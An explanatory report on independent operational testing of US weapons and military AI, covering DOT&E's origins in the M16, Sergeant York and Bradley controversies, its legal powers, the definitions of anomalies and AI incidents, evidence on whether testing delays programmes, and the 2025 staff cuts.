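# Independent Testing of Military AI and the Reporting of Anomalies

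## What is independent weapons testing, and what counts as an anomaly?

In independent weapons testing, people who neither buy nor build a weapon judge whether it works. Buyers and builders have budgets, deadlines and careers that depend on a good result, so armed forces give the decisive trial to someone else. In the United States that is usually a service test agency, an organisation within each military service that tries out new equipment with ordinary troops. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to sit above these agencies and oversee realistic tests of the most important programmes. A 2025 order cut the office from 94 people to 46, Military Times reported.

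All of these bodies belong to the Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025. The annual defence act keeps the older name in statute (Berger, Vera and Johnson, *The Procurement Lawyer*, 2026), while DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) uses "DoW".

Military AI is a loose term for several technologies. Target-recognition software picks out vehicles, ships or people in sensor images. Autonomous vehicles and weapons steer themselves, and some can select what to strike. Decision-support tools rank threats or propose plans to a commander. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports and answer questions. Testing rules cover some of these technologies better than others. The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how operational testers should handle AI and autonomy, concentrates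 on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, so it fits target recognition best. It does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward.

### One drone, from contract to fielding

Suppose the Army wants a drone that recognises vehicles, marks the tanks for an operator and carries a small missile, and the programme is costly enough to count as a major one. An Army programme office manages the money, schedule and contract. A contractor designs the aircraft and trains the software.

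Testing begins with planning. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs operational testing across the department, requires the programme manager to set up a joint test team at the start. The team includes the service test agency, future users, intelligence and safety staff, and specialists in fields such as AI and statistics. It advises on the contract as well as the tests. This early advice is important for an AI system because government testers can't examine its inner workings if the contract doesn't give them access to the contractor's data and model.

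Developmental testing comes next. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes it as work that contractors and the government do to get feedback on a design before production. Engineers fly the drone over known vehicles, count the tanks it finds and misses, and change the design while changes are still cheap. Under the AI manual, developers train the software on one set of images, tune it on another, and share a third set, for testing, with the government's testers. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It shares no images with the other sets and must include examples unlike the training data, such as, for this drone, a muddy tank under a net.

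Soldiers may then fly early versions in an operational assessment, which can reveal problems but cannot replace the main trial. The contractor builds a small first batch for that trial, a step the Pentagon calls low-rate initial production.

The main trial is operational testing. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to learn whether equipment works for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Army's service test agency, would run it. Ordinary soldiers would fly production-standard drones against jamming, decoys and an opposing force. The contractor's engineers would take no part unless the Army plans to have them support the drone in war. Under section 4171 of the same title, reproduced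 in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. For a major programme, testing may not start until the testing office has approved the plan in writing.

Live-fire testing means shooting at the weapon, or with it. The live-fire law, section 4172 in the official text on govinfo, applies to major systems with features that protect their users, to missile and large munitions programmes, and to anything else the Secretary of Defense designates. A drone has nobody aboard to protect, so the law may cover its missile but not the aircraft itself. The department's own instruction is broader and covers any critical system that can degrade, disable, deceive or destroy forces or missions. Live-fire testing of the aircraft may therefore be required only by a policy that the department can change.

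After the tests, the service test agency and the testing office each analyse the data. The testing office then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the drone is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress must receive that report before the department can decide to produce more than the first batch. Section 4171 does not require the report to be favourable, so the department may order thousands of drones even if the report finds that they do not work. But Congress, which votes the money, will already have the report.

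Testing continues after fielding. Follow-on tests check whether repairs worked and whether a new mission or threat has affected how well the system performs, and the instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. The programme manager must also decide in advance what will trigger retesting, such as the passage of time or a move to a different environment. For example, a system trained to recognise tanks in the desert needs retesting before it is used in a snowy forest.

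### What the verdict covers

The instruction defines effectiveness as how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested conditions. A drone that identifies 95 per cent of tanks is therefore still ineffective if its alerts reach the unit's gunners after the tanks have moved on.

Suitability is how well the forces can field a system and keep it in use. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, supply and the fit between the controls and the people who use them. If the drone needs an engineer from its manufacturer to restart its software every morning, it has a suitability problem.

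Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Attacks include cyber intrusion and electronic jamming as well as gunfire, so a drone that loses its link for ten minutes after a burst of jamming has failed on survivability even if it is physically undamaged. Testers also judge a weapon's lethality, meaning the damage it does to the target.

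### How the buying route changes who must test

The sequence above belongs to the major capability route, the traditional path for large programmes. The Pentagon has faster ones.

The middle tier pathway is for prototypes and rapid fielding. It replaces the initial operational test with an operational demonstration. If the drone will go straight into service, the service test agency must plan the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. If the drone will move to another pathway first, a preliminary evaluation is enough. The middle tier does not normally include follow-on testing.

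On the software pathway, a programme must deliver something usable within a year of committing its funds and add new capabilities at least once a year. The instruction requires an initial operational test to support fielding but allows a lighter operational assessment of a given release. The service test agency chooses between them based on how much the mission depends on the release. Its staff are also supposed to follow the developer's tests as they run, "as resources allow".

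Congress loosened these rules in December 2025. Section 218 of that year's defence act, reproduced by PolicyRisk in the notes to section 4171, requires an alternative route that exempts programmes from the initial operational test and the usual master plan for testing. The testing office keeps full access to raw test data and evaluates it independently, but it cannot require a particular test or approve plans in advance. War on the Rocks interprets the section as making certain software programmes eligible for this route without guaranteeing them access. The text looks broader, because it covers programmes that the Secretary designates and also defence programmes for software and related hardware that begin after the act, with no mention of designation for the second group. According to Bill Sponsor's list of its contents, a 2026 Senate defence bill would revise the requirement again. Under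 the current rules, if the Army bought the drone's recognition software as a separate new programme, the software might never undergo a single decisive trial before full deployment.

The department's latest operational-testing instruction dates from December 2024, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. But DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it and its partners would overhaul testing policy and merge contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as they can.

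Whichever route a programme takes, the testing office's role depends largely on its oversight list, which names the programmes whose operational or live-fire testing it supervises. A programme can be listed for its cost, for strong interest from Congress or the department, or for providing a critical combat capability. A cheap drone may meet none of these criteria. The service test agency would then test it without needing the testing office to approve the plan, and Congress would get no separate report.

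### Four kinds of independence

People who call a tester independent may mean any of four things, and a tester can have one without the others.

Organisational independence concerns whom testers report to. A service test agency reports to the head of its service, not to the officials who buy weapons, and the law makes the testing office's staff independent of every acquisition official in the department. The developmental testers inside a programme office lack this separation.

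The American arrangement is weakest on financial independence, because Section 4171 makes the programme under test pay for the required operational tests. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers' reliance on programmes for funding makes it hard to invest in digital tools when a programme has little money to spare. Managers of an over-budget programme also have a reason to want a shorter test. For major programmes, the testing office partly remedies this by approving the planned level of funding along with the test plan.

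A tester is technically independent when it can reach a judgement without relying on the developer's data, tools or experts. The law supports this by barring companies that worked on a system from setting the criteria for its operational evaluation. For the drone, technical independence comes largely from the withheld set of images. An agency that had to ask the contractor to assemble those images would depend on the contractor for everything that affected the score, even if the two were formally separate.

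Freedom to report means that testers can pass on their findings without others blocking or changing them. The director of the testing office may take views straight to the Secretary without anyone's clearance, and Congress must receive the report on a major programme exactly as the Secretary received it. This protection is limited because the President may remove the director, though the law requires an explanation to Congress.

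### Words for things that go wrong

Engineers, safety officers and AI researchers use overlapping words for faults, and the differences decide which office hears about an event.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Any behaviour that departs from the specification or from what people expect, whether or not it does harm | The software labels a parked tractor a tank for two seconds, then corrects itself |
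| Deficiency | A fault that someone has entered in a deficiency report, with a grade of severity, and that stays on the books until the programme fixes or accepts it | Analysts trace the tractor error to low sun and file a report |
| Mishap | An unplanned event that causes death, injury or damage and triggers a military safety investigation | The drone hits a hangar and injures a mechanic |
| Near miss | An event that could easily have become a mishap but did no harm | The drone passes a few metres from a crewed helicopter |
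| AI incident | An event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, leaves its approved limits, badly degrades a mission, or nearly does so | After an update the software reports so many false tanks that the unit misses the real column |

An anomaly is a raw observation, and its source may be outside the weapon. The instruction assigns a data authentication group to analyse anomalies in the system under test, the measuring instruments and the data. For example, a camera with a slow clock can make a prompt detection look late. Under the AI manual, testers also measure how often a system performed unintended tasks, which are one kind of anomaly.

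A person must decide whether an anomaly counts as a deficiency. The programme manager must keep a tracker of deficiencies and vulnerabilities and hold regular boards to review them. The instruction's glossary defines "vulnerability", roughly as a weakness that an enemy could exploit or an event could trigger, but it doesn't define "anomaly" or "deficiency". Two programmes could see the same output switch between "tractor" and "tank", and one might log it while the other dismissed it as noise.

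Mishaps and AI incidents overlap only in part. If a propeller snaps and the drone falls on a truck, that is a mishap in which the AI played no role. The false tanks in the table are an AI incident, but they caused no injury or damage, so they would not trigger an investigation under a safety system based on those harms.

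## Why did Congress create an independent testing office, and what powers did it get?

Until 1983, the US armed services largely judged their own weapons and reported the results to Congress. The M16 rifle, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the Bradley troop carrier became the standard examples of what could go wrong. Only the M16 scandal was over when Congress created the testing office. The Army was already buying the Sergeant York, and the worst of the fight over the Bradley came later and led to a separate law in 1986.

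### A rifle that passed with the wrong ammunition

American troops took the M16 to Vietnam in the mid-1960s, and many found that it jammed in firefights. A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord of Missouri investigated in 1967 and traced much of the trouble to the ammunition. The rifle's designers had developed it with one propellant, but the Army adopted another for mass production. The new propellant, called ball powder, made the rifle fire faster and left more fouling inside it. Colt, the manufacturer, warned that many rifles would exceed the permitted rate of fire with ball powder, so the Army let the company use the old powder in acceptance tests, even though most of the cartridges sent to Vietnam contained ball powder.

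Colt could keep delivering rifles, and the Army avoided a halt in the middle of a war. But the rifle had passed its tests with different ammunition from what the soldiers were given. Their letters home reached newspapers and members of Congress. The subcommittee concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition bordered on criminal negligence. Around the same time, the Army modified the rifle's buffer, began plating the chamber with chrome and issued more cleaning equipment.

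*Fighting With Failures*, a Reason magazine article by a campaigner at a taxpayers' group, blamed weak operational testing for the weapons failures of Vietnam. That explanation is incomplete for the M16. Troops had tried out the rifle before the Army changed the gunpowder, and no one was required to test it again after the change.

### From the Fitzhugh commission to the vote of 1983

In 1969 President Nixon appointed a Blue Ribbon Defense Panel to examine how the Pentagon organised itself, ran its research and bought equipment. It is often called the Fitzhugh commission, after its chairman, Gilbert W. Fitzhugh. Its July 1970 report gave operational testing a prominent place, according to the Pentagon magazine Defense AT&L (2014). A history by AFOTEC, the Air Force's service test agency, says studies of the period found that the commands developing new weapons and the commands that would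 use them had both lost their impartiality about the weapons. The panel therefore wanted each service to have a test organisation independent of both, under the service chief.

*What Happened to DT&E?* (Hutchison, 2014) reports that David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, issued three memoranda on testing in the first eight months of 1971. He told the services to make their operational testers "separate and distinct from the developing command", which led to today's service test agencies. The Air Force activated its agency at Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, in January 1974. By November 1971, Congress had also begun to require operational test results before the services bought new systems.

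Packard also created a department-wide testing director, but he put the post inside the office that ran major acquisitions. The panel had warned that evaluators who answer to the developer lose their objectivity, and the new arrangement repeated that problem at the department level. In October 1977 officials moved operational testing to the Pentagon's programme analysis staff. They could not agree on how to divide the staff and money, and in November 1978 the deputy secretary moved operational testing back.

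By 1982, Pentagon insiders were giving reporters the results of failed tests, and the stories ran in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits these stories with giving the bipartisan Congressional Military Reform Caucus the cause it had been looking for. Senator David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, introduced a bill for an independent director of testing in May 1982. He compared the military services to students who write, supervise and grade their own exam.

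Pentagon leaders and the defence industry opposed him. At a hearing in June 1983, Senator William Roth, a Delaware Republican, explained why he did not trust their judgement. In a statement reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he argued that a weapon project builds momentum because the contractor wants to reach production quickly, and so do the officers and civilians whose reputations depend on it. Roth saw benefits in that drive as long as somebody independent checked the product. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), testimony from the same day, reported that the department was so short of aerial targets and of equipment to simulate enemy electronic warfare that it was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. A new director could complain about the shortage but would need money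 to fix it.

The Senate adopted Pryor's amendment on 14 July 1983 by 91 votes to 5 (Voteview, 1983). Republicans controlled the chamber, and the reform had support from conservatives outside it, including Foelber, Hamm and Asman, who urged it in the Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*. Senators were probably less enthusiastic than the vote suggests. A hostile Aviation Week editorial, *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), reported that Senate leaders had accepted the idea as a compromise because they wanted to pass the defence bill before the August recess and save the money for the MX nuclear missile. President Reagan signed the bill on 24 September. The Pentagon set up the office in November, but 20 months passed before anyone filled the director's post.

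### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed 40-millimetre guns with a crew of three. The Army intended it to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft and planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a review published after the programme collapsed, described how managers tried to save time by scheduling less testing before production than usual and keeping supervision of the two competing contractors to a minimum. The winner, Ford Aerospace, signed a contract in May 1981 with three yearly production options at fixed prices. The Army had to exercise each option by a set date regardless of test results, so a manager who waited for better evidence risked losing a good price.

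Testifying for GAO, Henry Connor told a Senate committee how the testing had shrunk (*Statement of Henry W. Connor*, 1984). A check in November 1981 showed that faults from the competition remained. A planned seven-month reliability trial did not take place because the prototypes were not fit for the Army's testers to use, so the project manager and the contractor ran a smaller one. One durability test called for 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles of driving. The testers fired about 3,600 rounds before time ran out, and the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. The Army's data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer events than planned, which was accurate but left out the breakdowns.

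Ford had orders for 146 guns and the Army's programme was on budget, so neither had much reason to look for problems. But some officials around the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, doubted that the gun would work in combat, and in 1984 he ordered a five-day trial at Fort Bliss, Texas. Ford handled maintenance, repairs and data processing. The crew hit moving targets, but the gun had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks and coping with jamming at longer distances. In September Weinberger deferred further production. Congress also barred spending on the gun until initial testing was complete and the Secretary had certified that production was in the national interest, according to Voteview's summary of the bill.

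The gun's decisive tests came in 1985. It met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that testers checked under controlled conditions. The operational test, which ended in June, was the first to try it on a realistic battlefield, and by then the gun was in its fourth year of production. The Army concluded that it was significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. The new testing office concluded that it was only marginally better than other available air-defence weapons, did not do its job, and was out of action too often to be suitable for combat. Weinberger agreed with the office and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns.

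Critics said the final test was unfair. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the pilots playing Soviet crews could hover up to six kilometres from their targets, where they easily destroyed the forces the gun was protecting. Critics objected that real pilots could not hit anything from that distance over Europe's hills and under its low cloud. Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometres the standard, and Weinberger later gave the gun's failure against distant helicopters as a major reason for cancelling it. The Army also made an economic case, telling Weinberger that 263 guns could be finished for another $200 million, which Los Angeles Times (1986) reported was close to the likely cost of ending the contract. Independent testers determined whether the gun could hit those helicopters, after other officials had made a contestable choice about what counted as realistic.

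The office's evaluation of the Sergeant York mattered because Weinberger read and believed it. The 1983 law did not itself stop the gun. The department pointed out to GAO that it had decided to produce the weapon before the law passed.

### The Bradley and the live-fire law

The Bradley carries infantry into battle. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who supervised weapons testing for the Secretary's staff, suspected that Soviet weapons would penetrate the Bradley's aluminium armour, set fire to the fuel and detonate the ammunition stored beside the soldiers. He wanted to test this by firing Soviet weapons at a fully loaded vehicle. The Stimson Center's essay, which draws heavily on Burton's 1993 memoir, describes how others made the tests less severe. Early trials left out the stowed ammunition, fuel and lubricants. Later, some officials allowed test teams to use weaker enemy weapons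 and to aim away from anything that might burn. The night before one live-fire test, soldiers replaced the vehicle's ammunition with cans of water.

Burton believed Army officials wanted the Bradley to survive such tests so that its budget would be safe. His complaints reached the reform caucus in Congress, and public and official pressure eventually led to more realistic tests. According to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, an article by a watchdog group that campaigns for strict testing, the results were disastrous and forced the Army to rework the vehicle's armour and fire protection. The article also argues against Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought Burton was wrong and cited the Bradley's success in the 1991 Gulf War. That success is weak evidence about the original design, because the Army had strengthened many of its Bradleys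 by then. However, Burton was a party to the dispute, and his own account is the main source for the story of the water cans.

Congress passed the live-fire law in October 1986. It requires testers to fire munitions that troops are likely to meet in combat at a system "configured for combat". The U.S. Code defines that phrase as loaded with all the dangerous materials normally on board, including flammables and explosives, which rules out substituting water cans. The law also requires the tests early enough for designers to correct any flaws they reveal, and it puts the main emphasis on casualties among the people inside.

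### What the law gives the director

The rules are in three sections of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces. Older documents cite these sections under different numbers.

| Section today | Earlier numbers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | 136a from 1983, 138 from 1986 | The director's appointment, duties and access to data |
| 4171 | 2399 from 1989 | Operational testing before full production |
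| 4172 | 2366 from 1986 | Live-fire testing |

The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The law sets no fixed term. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* shows that Congress has also changed the reporting line. The director originally reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, without review or approval by anyone else. Congress removed that provision in 1993. A year later it gave the director the right to communicate views to the Secretary and deputy secretary without anyone else's agreement. The director therefore still has access to both officials, but the section no longer specifies the director's superior. In 2024 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, raised the idea of a new overall testing chief between the director and the Secretary.

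The director may see any record in the department that the director considers necessary, so a service cannot withhold a file by calling it irrelevant. The services must promptly hand over the results of all their operational tests. The director may also send observers to watch both the preparations for a test and the test itself. Soldiers had unloaded Burton's Bradley during the preparations. In 2018 Congress also gave the director prompt access to data on computer models and simulations, including the evidence that they are valid.

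The director approves the test plan for a major programme and decides how many copies of the weapon the testers need. The director can also bring a programme below the usual cost threshold under these rules by designating it as major.

The 1986 law banned the contractor's employees from operational tests, and a year later Congress added the exception for people who will support the weapon in war. Under that rule, Ford's mechanics could service a Sergeant York during a required operational test only if the Secretary planned for them to do so in combat, and they could not process the test data. The U.S. Code also bars the director from hiring a firm to advise on testing a system that the firm helped to develop, build or test, unless the director certifies in writing that the advice will be impartial. The department's inspector general reviews each waiver.

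The Secretary may attach comments to the report that Congress receives before full production. GAO's review of the Sergeant York described the 1983 law as requiring that report to *confirm* that a weapon works, but the law required it only to state *whether* the results confirm this. In 2006 Congress added a requirement for weapons that go into use, or get procurement money, before the final production decision. The director must now report on them as soon as practicable after the decision to use or fund them.

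The director has less power over live-fire testing. The director monitors and reviews the tests, a role Congress gave the testing office only in 1994, but the Secretary sends Congress the report that the live-fire law requires. The Secretary can waive full live-fire tests by telling Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical and explaining how else the department will assess the weapon. The President can suspend the law in war or mobilisation.

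Section 139 also entitles the director to "sufficient" professional staff, without giving a number. A 2026 version of the section, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, lets the director hire federally funded research centres if the Secretary provides the money.

### Influence without a veto

The director has no veto, so the department may buy a weapon even if the report condemns it. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) noted that the office cannot ensure that only proven systems go into full production, or that fielded weapons are safe and work as intended. Service officials also disputed the office's authority to demand further tests once full production had begun.

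The director's strongest formal power is to hold up a major programme's full production by refusing to sign its test plan, which lets the director bargain for a harder trial. GAO's review describes a case reminiscent of the M16. The Army had made more than 50 design changes to its Javelin anti-tank missile since the operational test and thought technical checks were enough. The testing office insisted on another operational test, in which soldiers carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army later fixed.

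GAO concluded that the office's effectiveness depends on its independence and its authority to report directly to Congress. A military service that ignores an unfavorable report has to defend its weapon before committees that have read the report and control the budget. The director can do nothing more if those committees want the weapon anyway, perhaps because a factory in a member's district builds it.

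### Was it a hollow victory?

*The decline of the test* (Asner, 2013), a conference paper by a historian in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, calls the 1983 law a "hollow victory". Before the law, one director oversaw all testing, from early development to follow-on trials. The new director had a more prestigious position but narrower responsibilities. In Asner's account, developmental testing and initial operational testing moved further down the chain of command. In the 1990s the Army and Air Force largely left developmental testing to contractors, and in 1999 the Pentagon dismantled its central office for it. By 2007 defence officials were reporting that half of all programmes failed their initial operational test.

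Hutchison, a former official for developmental testing, provides evidence for part of this. In November 1983 two senior officials proposed counting only field tests that used production articles as operational and leaving all earlier testing to the developmental side. In 1987 Congress separated the two further by barring the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. Attention and money then went to operational testing. Developmental work typically makes up more than 80 per cent of a programme's testing, yet in 2012 the Pentagon's central staff had $15.8 million to oversee it and $60.4 million to oversee operational testing.

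Asner's claim about initial operational testing is harder to accept. The 1983 law gave the director the power to approve test plans and required a report to Congress before full production, and the 1986 law barred programs from going further until they completed the initial test. The 1983 law also did not make the later decline inevitable. The 1999 closure was a separate decision, and Philip Coyle, then the director of the testing office, co-signed the plan for it. He and the acquisition chief hoped that a stronger testing office would improve early testing too.

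Defenders of the law answer that the old director's wide scope was of little use while that director worked for the people buying the weapons. When a House committee tried to repeal section 139 in 1995, Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, warned the Senate that the students would be grading their own exams again. He quoted defence secretaries from both parties. Dick Cheney had credited independent testing with saving more lives in the 1991 Gulf War than perhaps any other single initiative, and William Perry had called the office "the conscience of the acquisition process". Their praise doesn't measure the office's effect, but both men had received bad news from it. The Stimson Center also argues against merging the two kinds of testing again, because a tester who has helped to develop a weapon has a stake in its success.

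The Sergeant York case supports both sides. The Army and the testing office disagreed about the same trial, and without an independent director Weinberger might have heard only the Army's favourable account. But the trial came four years after Ford won the contract, because nobody had insisted on serious testing earlier, and a director confined to the end of the process could not have changed that. In 2009 Congress re-established a central office for developmental testing and left section 139 unchanged.

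## Does independent testing slow weapons down, and what happened when it was cut?

The armed services have complained about the testing office for most of its existence. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law accused it of needless oversight, asking for too much detail in reports, restricting the services' discretion over their own tests, and keeping contractors out of tests where the services wanted them. The next year the Pentagon asked Congress to narrow the office's role. GAO opposed the request because it addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did not adopt it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff, which did not require a new law.

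### The case for less oversight

Reformers first point to how long programmes take. As of June 2025, the Pentagon's major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from about 10 years in 2019, according to GAO. Operational testing comes near the end of that period, when the design is settled and production may already have begun. Fixing a fault found at that stage means paying for the repair, a retest and the refitting of any units already built, usually from a development budget that is nearly spent.

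The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress requested, noted that years can pass between the writing of a programme's requirements and its operational test. The enemy may have changed in that time, so a system can do everything its contract asks for and still disappoint in a trial against newer threats.

Managers also object to how the office makes its demands. In *After DOT&E*, an Energetics Technology Center account that is sympathetic to the cuts, Jones (2025) reports that programme offices sometimes call the process a "black box". They wait a long time for feedback, do not know what evidence would satisfy the reviewers, and then hear about new tests that were not in the original requirements. Jones acknowledges that some of those tests produced critical insights, but says others led to a lot of rework.

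The testing office also duplicates work done elsewhere. Each service already has a test agency that is independent of its buyers, so the office reviews plans written by independent testers and reanalyses their data. Its work also grew well beyond what the statute required. By Jones's account, it took on simulation, countermeasures and several survivability programmes, and its budget peaked at nearly $400 million. Even some officials who valued the office thought it had grown too large. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, called it useful but "burdensome" and said that scaling it back might make sense.

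The argument for speed is that if soldiers go to war with an old missile because the new one is still waiting for a trial, the delay may kill some of them, and nobody will write a report about it. Hegseth made the trade explicit in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

### What the extra tests turned up

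In 1997 GAO looked into the complaint about unnecessary tests by studying 13 weapons and recording how the testing office had changed the testing of each. The service testers were right that the office wanted more testing than they did. GAO said this was because programme and service officials were willing to accept more risk when they decided on production. It judged that the additional tests reduced uncertainty about whether the weapons would work.

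The Air Force needed the C-17 transport aircraft to drop large numbers of paratroopers while flying in close formation, but wanted to test this only after the decision on full production. The testing office insisted on testing it before the decision. Testers found that the turbulence behind each aircraft could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. When GAO published its report, the Army still had not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation.

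The office also pushed the Navy to run five flight tests of a new version of its Standard missile, some against realistic targets. The Navy had planned two safety flights against targets that did not resemble the threat. While helping to plan a test of the Javelin anti-tank missile, the office noticed that the Army had written no tactics for using it, and the Army then wrote them.

More testing sometimes helped a programme make its case for funding. The Army wanted money for new Longbow Apache helicopters, and the office insisted that a company flying the older Apache go through the same exercises so that testers could compare the two. They recorded 300 lethal engagements by the new model and 75 by the old one. The new model was about eight times as survivable, and it never fired on its own side, while the old one did so 34 times.

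The 13 cases are also evidence against the charge of duplication, because much of what the office contributed was testing that the service agencies had not planned. They are weaker evidence about delay, because GAO was examining the quality of testing, and 13 cases cannot establish how often an additional test took months and found nothing.

### How much delay, and how much money?

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) came closer to measuring how much independent testing slows programmes. According to Inside Defense's *New GAO report refutes notion DOD weapons testers impede acquisition programs*, legislation had just come before Congress to remove obstacles that the Pentagon's operational test office was supposedly putting in the way of programmes. GAO asked acquisition and test officials in the services which programmes had significant disputes with the office between fiscal years 2010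 and 2014. They named 42 of the 454 programmes the office oversaw in that period. GAO then examined ten of the 42, choosing some with the most serious disputes in each service.

It found that the office had valid concerns in all ten. In seven of them, settling the dispute had only a limited effect on cost or schedule. The other three were large enough to involve the department's top leaders:

| Programme | What the testing office wanted | Cost or delay |
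|---|---|---|
| A new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer | An unmanned ship with the new radar and combat system, so that testers could fire anti-ship missiles at it without risking a crew | $320–470 million, of which the office thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment |
| F-35 fighter | Better equipment for simulating enemy electronic warfare | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
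| *Gerald R. Ford* aircraft carrier | A shock trial, which means setting off an explosive charge underwater near the ship, before its first deployment | One to six months' delay to the deployment |

The carrier dispute shows why delay is hard to measure. The Navy wanted to hold the shock trial on the second ship of the class rather than the first, five to seven years later. That would have got the first carrier to sea sooner, but the Navy would have built more ships before discovering any weakness in the design. Jones reports that Congress eventually required the trial the office wanted.

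GAO's method probably caught most of the open disputes, since the officials who named them had good reason to complain. It was less suited to finding delays that nobody contested, because a manager who accepted a longer test to avoid a quarrel would not appear among the 42. Officials also told GAO that final approval of test plans could take too long, and that senior people in the testing office sometimes rejected plans that its action officers, the staff who follow individual programmes, had already agreed to. Over the five years the office approved 245 master plans and 375 operational test plans and turned down only 14 documents, but the approval figures include plans that were approved slowly.

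The usual estimate is that operational testing adds about 1 per cent to the cost of acquiring a system. That figure is an average from the office's own 2011 review of 78 programmes, and GAO pointed out that testing can still be expensive in the years when it takes place. Also in 2011, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who had no obvious interest in protecting the testers, commissioned an independent assessment. It found no significant evidence that testers typically impose unplanned requirements, cost or delay.

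DOT&E also ran a statistical analysis of delayed programmes and found no evidence that problems in carrying out the tests made delays longer. The discovery that a weapon did not perform did lengthen them. DOT&E was judging its own responsibility for delays, so its analysis deserves some suspicion, but the result is consistent with GAO's. Jones, the office's critic, cites GAO's 2015 study to support the view that cutting the office to gain speed is "a false economy".

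### Earlier testing or less of it?

The office's analysis does support one part of the reformers' case. Delays were longer when a problem first appeared in operational testing than when it appeared in developmental testing, because by then the design was harder to change. The reformers and the office's defenders disagree about whether the remedy is to test earlier or to test less.

Programmes cause some of the delay themselves. DOT&E reported that operational tests kept exposing serious problems that developmental testing had missed or could not have revealed. It also reported problems that programmes had known about and not fixed, and independent testing did not cause the delay in those cases.

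The Defense Science Board wanted a thorough change in how the Pentagon tests. After 11 meetings with testers, laboratories and companies, its task force recommended continuous testing that starts before a formal programme exists and carries on into training and operations. It admired commercial firms that build, test and revise in quick cycles. However, it recommended keeping the Pentagon's existing oversight structure after comparing it with two reorganisations. One would have merged developmental and operational oversight under a new director, and the other would have moved operational testing to the under secretary for research and engineering. The board concluded that neither was likely to make testing faster and that both would probably create serious problems. It did not consider shrinking the testing office, so its finding is only indirect evidence against the 2025 order.

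The board also found causes of delay unrelated to oversight. Test ranges had a backlog of about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction. At the recent rate of about $100 million a year, the department would need 65 years to clear it. Only 7 per cent of the programmes on the oversight list were developing a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that engineers update to match the real one and can use to test changes early.

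GAO reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. It compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices it had observed in leading companies: bringing testers in early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and collecting users' opinions throughout. It also visited three test organisations and read the documents of eight weapon programmes. The policies for software and urgent purchases partly followed the four practices, but those for the major capability and middle tier pathways, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

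GAO compared testing to the "canary in the coal mine". In its account, programmes begin with optimistic promises about cost, schedule and performance, and tests later show that the promises were unrealistic. Managers then report that testing has delayed them. GAO also criticised the testing system as reactive and of little help to anyone trying to develop a weapon faster.

GAO's 13 recommendations mostly repeat the same three proposals for the department and the services. Testers should help write the acquisition strategy, test plans should include repeated rounds of testing with digital twins, and users should have a formal way to comment throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations outright and five in part. The Navy rejected the one on formal agreements with users and offered instead to recommend that managers invite fleet representatives to planning meetings. GAO reported that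 all 13 were still open in March 2026, with target dates as late as January 2028.

Bringing testers in early takes more of their time, because they have to follow a programme for years instead of testing it once at the end. The Pentagon agreed to this approach in the same year that it cut most of the office's civilian posts.

### The order of 27 May 2025

In his memo, Hegseth gave efficiency as the main reason for the cuts. He wrote that a comprehensive internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year. The review has not become public. According to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the department told her in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting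 team, had taken part in the review.

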